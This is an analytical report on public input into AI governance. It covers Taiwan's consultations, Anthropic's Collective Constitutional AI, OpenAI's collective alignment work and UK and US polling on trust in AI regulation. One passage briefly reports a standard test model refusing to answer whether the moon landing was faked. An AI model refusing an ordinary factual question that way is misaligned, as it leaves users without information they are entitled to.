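In 2015 Taiwan's government had to decide how to respond to Uber's use of drivers without taxi licences. It put the question to the public on Polis through vTaiwan, a consultation project that volunteer programmers had set up with officials. Lord Holmes writes in City AM that the policy included recommendations from the public and from interested parties such as the taxi unions. The following year the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that passengers hail by app.

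Uber did not immediately accept the new rules. It suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-hire firms. The rules are still the clearest case of opinion mapping leading to regulation. It probably helped that the dispute was narrow, both sides wanted it settled, and officials had committed to the process before they knew the result.

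In 2023 Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens discussed the uses, risks and regulation of AI, partly online and partly in person. Participants voted on statements, including one about whether governments should slow AI development. Another said that people would have to accept less transparency than they were used to, but that AI's benefits would make this worthwhile. This statement was badly drafted because someone who expected less transparency but didn't think the benefits justified it could not express both views with one vote.

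These assemblies had little visible effect on the law. Taiwan passed a general AI law in December 2025, but by then it had a new president and a new digital minister, and any influence from 2023 would be hard to trace.

An assembly on online fraud in March 2024 has a better claim to have influenced policy. Taiwanese social media was full of advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities recommended fake investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then spent a day discussing remedies online in small groups, a format closer to a mini-public than to Polis. Participants strongly favoured making the platforms responsible. In July, while the subject still mattered to them, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that obliges large platforms to verify who their advertisers are and to remove scams. Fraud was already a leading public complaint,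 so legislators might well have passed something similar anyway.

The organisers of the February 2025 Paris summit used opinion mapping on a larger scale. In autumn 2024, the French platform Make.org invited anyone to submit short proposals for making AI serve the public good and to vote on other people's proposals. More than 11,000 people took part, and over 200 expert organisations contributed separately. Participants selected themselves, as they do in written consultations, so the votes may not represent the wider public. The governments' closing statement is too general to show whether the public's proposals affected it.

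### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. A model produces two answers to a prompt, a second model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this more transparent than training on the individual choices of paid raters, because the public can read and debate the principles. People outside the company could also write the principles, which Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* gives as a reason for working with Anthropic on the 2023 exercise.

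*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, sex, income and region, though not on race, which it did not track. Because pilot participants had been confused, the researchers admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They thought this would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about AI and discussed it, so the filter probably excluded a large share of the population, including many people whom AI will affect even though they have taken no interest in it.

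Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant. (The researchers give this average as 34, which is actually the number of votes per statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. The software found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

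Next, the researchers took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, roughly the score of a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups. They matched the number because they did not know how a much longer text would affect training. As a result, the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much support a public idea needed, and a shorter constitution would have raised the cut-off.

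They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that this produced 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58. About half the ideas overlapped. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

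Axios read too much into the 50 per cent overlap when it took the figure as a sign of how far Silicon Valley is from the public. The figure measures how many ideas the two lists share, and Anthropic had never opposed helping people with disabilities; its list just did not mention them specifically. The high scores overstate how much Americans agree about AI. They agreed on most statements, but the method discarded the ones that divided them. One group wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other wanted something like the reverse. Neither statement reached the constitution, so the public's text gives the model no guidance on that question. The researchers acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

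*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score was meant to prevent that, but it protects only the groups the software finds. Blind people, for instance, might be spread across both opinion groups, in which case their votes would have no extra weight. The principle on disability succeeded because the majority supported it.

### What the public's principles changed

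Anthropic trained two small test models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other the standard one. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine traits in a standard test of social stereotypes, with a relatively large improvement on disability. Raters found the two equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, equivalent to choosing it about 53 times in 100. That difference was only just statistically significant.

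The two models sometimes answered differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. This contrast fits the public's preference for objectivity, but the researchers chose prompts they expected to bring out such differences.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* did not measure how faithfully either of its models followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how far such a model obeys any specific principle. It also cites earlier work in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a fairly harmless assistant, and specific principles added finer control. If the same is true here, much of the public's text may have made little difference. *Collective Constitutional AI* also acknowledges that it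 was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, some of which were unrelated to the principles the public had added.

Anthropic never used the public's constitution to govern a product, but when it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. It has since written a new constitution, which Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* describes as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The company publishes it partly so that people can give useful feedback, a much smaller role than choosing the principles. *Examining Constitutional AI*, a critique by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues for the Integrity Institute, questions whether "constitution" is the right word for such a document and recommends that Anthropic cite international human rights law in it.

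### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input to AI. OODA Loop reports that the programme led to a Collective Alignment team, which would build a system for "encoding" the public's views into OpenAI's products. By February 2025 the company had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the studies led to some changes to the Model Spec but did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

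OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise from August of that year. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read.

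The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time, so OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with its rules. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random ranking would have scored 50 per cent if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as seems likely. It also depends on how one language model interprets a document that OpenAI says leaves a lot open to interpretation. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

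OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and drafted the rules, and a model checked whether the reasons supported the rules. The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed, such as the importance people attached to indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but no researcher could read the reasons of a million people.

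The proposals then went through internal review. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the AI news site LLMBase, lists the main results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more content tailored to particular individuals or groups, although participants had supported this. It also put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which they had also supported. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

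In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset of the reasons behind the rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria, some written in advance and some by participants, for good answers to 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some people wanted no religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both preferences. A shorter version has at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

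They also tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the study. When two new answers scored differently, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. So the criteria predict preferences better than chance, but a model that followed them closely would still often give a user the answer she liked less.

### The company chooses the questions and keeps the decision

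Both companies decided what to ask. OpenAI selected every prompt and concedes that this shaped the feedback. Anthropic's participants could raise their own points, but they started from 21 example statements, seven of which came directly from its constitution. Anthropic says these are unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first voters would have seen many of them. That may be true of the rankings, but the examples were meant to show people what kind of statement to write, and in pilots without them people wrote statements that the researchers considered out of scope. The examples therefore probably influenced what the public talked about, which matters more than how a few statements ranked.

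The companies also decided what to do with participants' answers. OpenAI defends this by pointing to risks that participants could not see, because each of them judged single responses without considering what would happen if a rule applied to hundreds of millions of conversations. This argument is good for tailored political content. A voter may enjoy a leaflet written just for her, but a country may be worse off if software writes a different one for every voter. However, a company could use the same argument to overrule almost any answer, by citing risks that only it can assess.

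Outsiders could check such arguments if companies published each proposal, how much support it had, and why they accepted or rejected it. OpenAI did part of this by announcing which changes it had and had not adopted and by releasing its data. By the standard of *consult* on the participation spectrum, it did better than Canada's government did with its AI strategy. Anthropic was unusually frank about its method and listed its own doubtful choices, but it said much less about what it would do with the result. Neither company promised beforehand to adopt anything.

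Companies should therefore make modest claims about these exercises, and OpenAI does not always do so. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves, but a thousand people ranking answers have no control if OpenAI is free to ignore them.

Most other developers publish less about how their models should behave. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed rules of behaviour available for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Meta had paid for Deliberative Polls on chatbots, but without published rules, outsiders could not compare what participants wanted with what its models were supposed to do.

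### How a model behaves and whether to build it

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises were both about how a model should behave. Neither company asked participants whether it should build more powerful models, or how quickly, and the design of the exercises left little room to raise those questions. Anthropic needed statements that it could turn into instructions beginning "Choose the response that", which ruled out statements like "Anthropic should stop training larger models". Moderators even removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. A participant in OpenAI's study who thought the company should not release its next model could only rank the four answers provided.

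Questions about how a chatbot behaves and questions about whether to build its successor need different evidence. Someone may think a chatbot is polite, fair and accurate and still believe that its successor is too dangerous to build. Their votes on the chatbot's behavior don't measure that belief, so a company that cited those votes as public support for its work would be misusing them.

A company could ask the public how fast AI should be developed, and publish the answers, without promising to follow them. It could fairly decline to make that promise on the grounds that its competitors would carry on regardless and that such decisions belong to governments. Taiwan's government put a one-line statement about slowing AI down to its citizens in 2023. The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues propose would go further on a related question, because their members could refuse to let a company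 train a model on people's data at all, whereas participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises had no way to refuse anything.

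## What surveys show about trust in AI and its regulation

Governments and newspapers use surveys to find out what a whole country thinks about AI, because people who reply to consultations are self-selected and citizens' panels are usually too small to measure public opinion. In Britain and the United States, most respondents want AI regulated, and many distrust the companies that build it and the governments that oversee it. But these proportions vary a great deal depending on whom pollsters ask and how.

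### Who answers

Pollsters draw a probability sample by picking people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) did this for its first Public Engagement Survey, drawing 83,694 addresses from the Royal Mail's list and inviting up to four people at each to reply online or on paper. Many commercial pollsters, including YouGov, rely mainly on people who have signed up to take surveys. These opt-in samples are cheap and quick, but people who volunteer for online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than other people, which matters in a survey about AI.

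Probability samples have a milder form of the same problem, because most people ignore the invitation. Only about 21 per cent of the adults at DSIT's addresses replied. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a response rate of 62 per cent for a survey in late 2024. The institute, which researches AI policy and has called for stronger laws, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research. They invited 5,650 members of a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 3,513 replied. This rate isn't comparable with DSIT's, because it leaves out everyone who had declined to join the panel.

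Pollsters then weight the answers. If people over 65 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers twice. The two institutes also had to give some people less weight, because they had invited extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds so that they could analyse each group separately. They wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but the panel had only 353 Black members, and 198 of those replied. Weighting gives those 198 people the right influence on the national total, but they may still differ from the members who did not reply.

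### The margin of error

If a share p of a simple random sample of n people gives a certain answer, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For about 95 samples in 100, the true figure lies within the margin of error of the sample's figure. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. For a sample of that size and an even split, the standard formula gives a margin of 2.1 points, but Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives 2.9. The formula assumes that everyone counts equally, and a weighted sample contains less information than its size suggests. This one is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

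Other pollsters are less careful. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* gives a margin of 3 points for 1,002 registered voters, which is what the simple formula produces. Fox seems to have ignored the effect of weighting, which makes its poll look almost as precise as one with twice as many people. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass* gives a margin of 2.7 points for 2,911 British adults and an "effective analytical base" of 2,774. A simple random sample of 2,774 would have a margin of 1.9 points, so either "effective analytical base" has an unusual meaning or one of the figures is wrong.

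By the simple formula, DSIT's survey of 30,698 respondents has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. This covers only random sampling error, not any bias from badly worded questions or from the four in five adults who did not reply.

### "AI" and its uses

In a survey of more than 2,000 adults commissioned in 2025 by Nesta, a British innovation charity, 41 per cent believed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). In the Ada and Turing survey a year earlier, 91 per cent thought facial recognition would be beneficial in policing, and 86 per cent said the same of software that assesses the risk of cancer from a scan. The police are part of the public sector, so if both surveys are right and opinion did not shift much in between, at least 32 per cent of adults objected to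 AI in public services but saw a benefit in police use of facial recognition.

That is not necessarily a contradiction, since something can be both useful and dangerous. But people who hear only the word "AI" may think of a chatbot or a robot from a film, so two respondents who give the same answer may have different technologies in mind. Nesta's statement, at least as Horton words it, also combines two opinions, so someone who thinks AI is safe but wants a human to decide her benefits claim agrees with only half of it.

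The Ada and Turing survey avoided this by asking about eight uses separately. The table shows six of them.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
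| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

No single figure for "trust in AI" could summarise this table. Many people also see benefit and danger in the same use. For police facial recognition, 91 per cent of respondents thought it was beneficial and 39 per cent were concerned about it, so at least 30 per cent held both views.

Views on explanations also differ between general and specific questions. For automated decisions in general, only 8 per cent of respondents said accuracy mattered more than an explanation. But 54 per cent worried about unclear decisions on loans and on welfare, compared with 41 per cent for cancer scans. Patients may reasonably care more about whether the software finds a tumour than about how it finds it.

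### How wording changes the answer

DSIT's survey shows how wording can affect answers. When DSIT asked about organisations using data to uncover patterns and trends, 72 per cent of adults were comfortable with government doing this and 54 per cent with businesses. When it asked about using data to make better decisions and deliver services, both figures were 77 per cent. A journalist could use the first question to report that Britons trust government more than business, or the second to report that they trust the two equally. The phrase "better decisions" implies a good result, although a business may make decisions that are better only for itself.

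Answers to questions about trade-offs depend even more on wording. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a poll of 1,928 UK adults commissioned in late 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker is an associate director. In it, 89 per cent agreed that companies should not release AI products until they have proved them safe, even if this slows things down. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), by ITIF, an American think tank that promotes innovation, reports a much closer result. Respondents were asked whether the UK should put technological leadership or responsible development first, and 39 per cent chose leadership while 43 per cent chose responsible development.

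Opinion may have moved in the year or so between the polls, but probably not by that much. Slowing things down is a vague drawback that few people would expect to affect them, whereas ITIF named something attractive that the country might lose. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them. That tendency cannot explain all of Ada's result, because only 38 per cent agreed that it is important to keep up with other countries even if this means lighter rules.

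The Ada Lovelace Institute and ITIF each published a figure that suited its own views. Both could have done so honestly, because whoever writes the question chooses what respondents must give up, and that choice can decide the result. Company surveys call for the same caution. Shift, which makes a web browser, surveyed 1,448 Americans about AI tools that answer questions. *Americans rely on AI but overwhelmingly want government regulation, survey finds* (General, 2026) reports that 79 per cent supported regulating these tools. But only about 35 per cent wanted strong oversight, and the rest of the 79 per cent chose something milder. The same answers therefore show both that respondents overwhelmingly want regulation and that most do not want strong regulation.

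### What 72 per cent of people said

The most quoted figure from the Ada and Turing survey is that 72 per cent of the UK public say laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Respondents were not asked whether they favour regulation, although many people have since taken the figure to mean that 72 per cent do.

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, give the wording of a survey question: "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" Respondents could tick any number of eight measures. These included laws that ban some uses of technology and guide the use of all AI, approval by a government regulator, and a procedure for appealing to a human specialist, which 65 per cent ticked.

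The share of people who favour regulation could be higher or lower than the 72 per cent who ticked the box about laws. A software developer might tick it because strict rules would make AI less worrying, but still oppose those rules because he thinks they would cost too much. An illustrator whose work was used to train a model without her permission might support a ban but leave the box empty because she expects no law to make her comfortable.

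The headline of the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), reports the finding correctly, but the text below it presents the same figure as part of a "strong public demand for laws, regulation and action on AI policy". By December, Parker was writing that the public had never wanted regulation more, which two surveys cannot show.

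Other questions in the 2024 survey are better evidence for her view. For example, 88 per cent thought it important that public authorities, and not only companies, be able to halt a product that could seriously harm people. The 72 per cent figure may well understate support for some kind of regulation. But these other questions did not mention any drawbacks of regulation, so the answers do not show how much people would give up for it.

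### The rise from 62 per cent

In the previous survey, which Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) describes, 62 per cent had ticked the box about laws. The institutes had questioned just over 4,000 adults in November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The margin of error for the difference between the two surveys, before weighting, is

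1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 4,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. If weighting widened it by as much as it did for AP-NORC's poll, it would be about 2.9. The change was ten points, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The earlier survey covered Great Britain and the later one the whole UK. The difference matters little, because only about 3 per cent of the UK's people live in Northern Ireland. If opinion in Great Britain had not changed and every adult in Northern Ireland had ticked the box, the UK figure would have been about 63 per cent.

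Differences in the questionnaires and the samples are harder to rule out, because different people took part each time and the later survey included the extra respondents from particular groups. The institutes call their comparisons indicative of trends, "not conclusive evidence of changes over time". Concern also rose on questions without boxes to tick, so people ticking more boxes in 2024 would not fully explain the change. The share who were concerned about AI in welfare assessments, for example, rose from 44 to 59 per cent. The most likely explanation is that people really became more worried between 2022 and 2024 and looked to the law for reassurance.

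### Support for an independent regulator

According to Parker, 89 per cent of respondents to Ada's late 2025 poll said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1 per cent said it was not at all important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89 per cent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and the institute's press release used nearly the same words. Parker gives separate figures for the powers: 89 per cent wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, 85 per cent wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access, and 82 per cent supported compulsory safety testing. These results all show support for regulation, but rating independent regulation as important is not quite the same as supporting a new regulator with specific powers.

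The UK has no such regulator, so respondents were comparing a hypothetical body with no track record to companies and a government that have made many mistakes. Some of that support would probably disappear once the regulator had approved a dangerous system or blocked a popular one.

American pollsters also get different answers depending on which regulators they offer. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of US voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry. A bipartisan agency staffed by independent experts might satisfy nearly everyone, but neither headline finding shows which of those features people care about.

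### Politics

Navigator also found that 66 per cent of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12 per cent want less. Navigator publishes advice on political messages as well as polls, so its findings deserve some caution. But other pollsters also find large majorities for more regulation. One example is *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026), which also reports that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines.

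The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In Navigator's poll, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation. The gap was wider in AP-NORC's poll, where 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. It was only six points in the Fox poll, which made voters choose between protecting the public interest (80 per cent overall) and promoting innovation (19 per cent). Few people oppose protecting the public interest, so the question probably doesn't measure disagreement about what that would involve.

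Voters in the Fox poll were much more divided over international cooperation, the purpose of the Bletchley summit. They favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries over acting alone by 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of British respondents with the most right-wing third. Their chapter in the annual *British Social Attitudes* series uses the same 3,513 people as the Ada and Turing survey, so its 72 per cent figure does not independently confirm the survey's. The researchers subtracted each person's level of concern about a use of AI from the benefit they saw in it, which gives a score between −3 and +3. For welfare assessments, the left averaged −0.6 and the right +0.2. For police facial recognition, the averages were +0.8 and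 +1.5. Both groups averaged −0.7 for driverless cars.

Politics made less difference to answers about laws. On the left, 76 per cent ticked the box, compared with 70 per cent on the right. The chapter's summary calls support "equally high", which is slightly too strong, because the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, income and other traits. Digital skills and household income were more strongly linked to the answers than politics was.

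The researchers also divided people into libertarians and authoritarians, and 77 per cent of libertarians ticked the box about laws, compared with 67 per cent of authoritarians. The scale in *British Social Attitudes* measures views on matters such as obedience, censorship and tough sentences. A libertarian on this scale is closer to a social liberal, who might well want the law to restrain both companies and the police. The chapter sometimes suggests that "libertarian" means someone who wants a small state, which would make the result strange.

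### Income, ethnicity and age

People on low incomes saw less net benefit in most of the eight uses, even after the Ada and Turing researchers controlled for education, age, digital skills and ethnicity. The researchers suggest that people on low incomes may be worried about systems that decide on loans and benefits, which can do more harm to someone with little money. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

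Sippy and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write that people with low incomes are more concerned about all eight uses. In the Ada and Turing report, which uses the same data, 42 per cent of low-income respondents were concerned about large language models, compared with 47 per cent of the public. Low-income respondents were also less likely to see a benefit in these models, so many of them may have had little experience with chatbots.

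Fifty-seven per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The survey included 198 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points before weighting, so the 18-point gap between them and the public is unlikely to be due to chance. They have good reason to worry, because there is evidence that some of these systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. But 80 per cent of each group thought large language models were beneficial, compared with 63 per cent of the public, so their concern about facial recognition does not reflect a general distrust of AI.

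Younger people are less supportive of regulation than older people. In the Fox poll, 66 per cent of voters under 30 put the public interest before innovation, compared with 88 per cent of those aged 65 and over. When people in Britain were asked who should be responsible for the safe use of AI, those aged 18 to 44 tended to favour companies over an independent regulator, while those over 55 preferred the regulator.

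### Trust in companies and governments

In surveys, "trust in AI" may mean trust in a system, its maker, a regulator or the government's official position, and people's answers often differ between them. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* notes that even people with good personal experiences of AI worry about its effect on society. In Shift's survey, 60 per cent of Americans trusted AI systems at least somewhat, but only 16 per cent trusted them a great deal.

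Companies are trusted less. In Ada's 2025 poll, 51 per cent of UK adults did not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest. Parker says this figure includes social media companies. But Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog post that reprints the press release, lists social media companies separately and puts distrust of them at 69 per cent. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so anyone quoting the figures should first check the original questionnaire.

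The blog post also reports that 59 per cent of UK adults did not trust the government. Horton gives a compatible figure from Nesta's poll, in which 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. The British government is therefore less trusted than some of the AI companies it may want to reassure people about.

Americans seem equally doubtful. In a May 2026 CBS News survey, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people use AI appropriately. Large majorities believed that companies promote AI to gain power and to replace workers, though smaller majorities believed they also want scientific and medical advances. In AP-NORC's poll, 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was handling AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue. Another 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party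 would do a good job.

None of these pollsters asked the same questions in both countries, so their figures cannot show which public is more distrustful.

People in both countries nevertheless want companies to take responsibility. In the Fox poll, 54 per cent of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than said the same of the federal government. In the Ada and Turing survey, 58 per cent named AI companies among those most responsible for safety, and the same share named an independent regulator. These answers are compatible with distrust, because people can hold companies responsible for safety and still want government oversight.

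### Having a say

Half the respondents in the 2024 survey said that current decisions about AI do not represent their views and values, and 27 per cent said that they do. Among people aged 65 to 74, 57 per cent said their views and values were not represented, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. According to the University of Edinburgh, 60 per cent of UK adults in the institute's 2025 survey felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

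A person can have no input into a decision that still reflects her values, so this should not be treated as a ten-point rise. Most people have no direct input into most government decisions, so the 60 per cent would be easier to interpret alongside the equivalent figure for areas such as water policy or defence. If people felt equally shut out of those, the problem would be with government in general, and a citizens' assembly on AI would address only a small part of it.

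In the same poll, according to Parker, 84 per cent were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. The press release reported this as a fear that the government "will" favour its partnerships with large companies, but people can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. Even so, such a high figure suggests that many people doubt the government will put the public first.

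### First reactions, priorities and deserved distrust

Only 18 per cent of the UK public had heard of using AI to assess welfare claims, but 59 per cent were concerned about it. So at least 41 per cent were concerned about something they had first heard of in the questionnaire. Ministers should know about these concerns, but some would probably change with evidence and discussion, as the Belgian panel members' trust in AI did.

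Surveys are also poor at measuring how much people care. In the Fox poll, 77 per cent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But they were answering questions about AI, and people can call a problem urgent without weighing it against others. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but rank it behind inflation and the economy. Voters who want strict rules for AI may still choose candidates based on other issues, such as food prices.

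No survey can show whether people's distrust of AI is deserved. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, which announced the Tony Blair Institute's poll, includes the view that governments have a legitimate role in building "healthy public attitudes" to AI's risks and benefits. Judging which attitudes are healthy requires examining the AI systems themselves. In DSIT's survey, 74 per cent of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. Chatbots do invent facts, so reducing that concern without making chatbots more accurate would leave people worse informed.

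People's reports of harm also need checking. The Ada and Turing report says that 67 per cent of the public have experienced AI-generated harms at least a few times, including false information, fraud and deepfakes. But the survey asked about harms that *may* have come from AI, and for each kind of harm at least 20 per cent of respondents were unsure whether it had. Coming across a fake video is also different from losing money because of one. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of how many people believe they have seen a deepfake, but finding out how many are right would require examining the videos.

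## How official statements on risk and benefit change trust

A government that wants people to trust AI must decide how much to say about its dangers. On the day of the Bletchley Declaration, Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the British professional body for IT, said that its positive view of AI was "important to build public trust". Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, told reporters that people were overlooking the good AI could do, such as relieving doctors and teachers of paperwork. Seven months earlier, her department had instead argued in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) that public trust in AI would suffer unless the risks, along with wider concerns about bias and discrimination, were addressed.

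Both claims can be true, because Parmar's is about what officials say and the white paper's is about what they do. A government could make AI safer and also speak positively about it. The claims conflict when there is a danger that nobody has dealt with yet, as is usual with frontier AI, because ministers must then either mention it and sound less positive or leave it out.

Besides cheerfulness, Parmar wanted everyone in a high-stakes AI job to be a licensed professional. The white paper called for the public to keep seeing "how the benefits of AI can outweigh the risks", which assumes that they do. By July 2023 Viscount Camrose was putting the case more bluntly. City AM's *Parliament debates the pressing case for AI regulation* quotes him telling the Lords that the public would not trust AI unless regulation addressed its significant risks, although the white paper's principles had no legal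 force. At Bletchley, Věra Jourová of the European Commission rejected the choice between risk and benefit and thought the debate had to be about both at once, as Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre.

The Tony Blair Institute has made the fullest case for building trust to speed up adoption. In its 2025 poll, 38 per cent of UK adults named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using AI, the most common answer. Thirty-nine per cent saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy, and 20 per cent mainly as an opportunity. The institute wants "justified trust", which it says marketing cannot produce because it depends on systems that work and on public confidence in the intentions behind AI. It also advises political leaders to talk about uses that people can relate to, such as quicker medical appointments, but a government that followed only this part of the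 advice would be marketing AI.

The institute also found that 26 per cent of people who use AI weekly see it as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of those who do not use it. Use and trust may reinforce each other, as the institute describes, but a single survey cannot show how much of the gap arises because using AI builds trust and how much because people who distrust AI avoid it. Persuading a wary person to try a chatbot might therefore raise their trust less than these figures suggest.

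### Why one failure outweighs one success

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He blamed conflicts over risk on social and technological changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than on public ignorance. His evidence came from an experiment in which participants read 45 statements about a nuclear power plant and said how each would change their trust in its managers. Some statements were good news, such as careful record keeping, and others were bad news.

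Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed Slovic's data on trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant, using a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and drunk employees did the most damage. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust the most. Regular public hearings ranked much lower, and gifts to local charities ranked last. Participants were imagining these events, but their answers suggest that giving local people power over a danger builds more trust than holding public hearings about it.

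Slovic thought people pay more attention to bad news, and that accidents are easier to notice than days on which nothing happens. But trust would fall faster than it rises even if people weighed all the evidence correctly. Imagine that people think it 80 per cent likely that an official source is reliable. When a reliable source declares a product safe, the product fails 5 per cent of the time. When an unreliable one does so, the product fails half the time. If people see the product fail, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives the new probability that the source is reliable:

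(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.29

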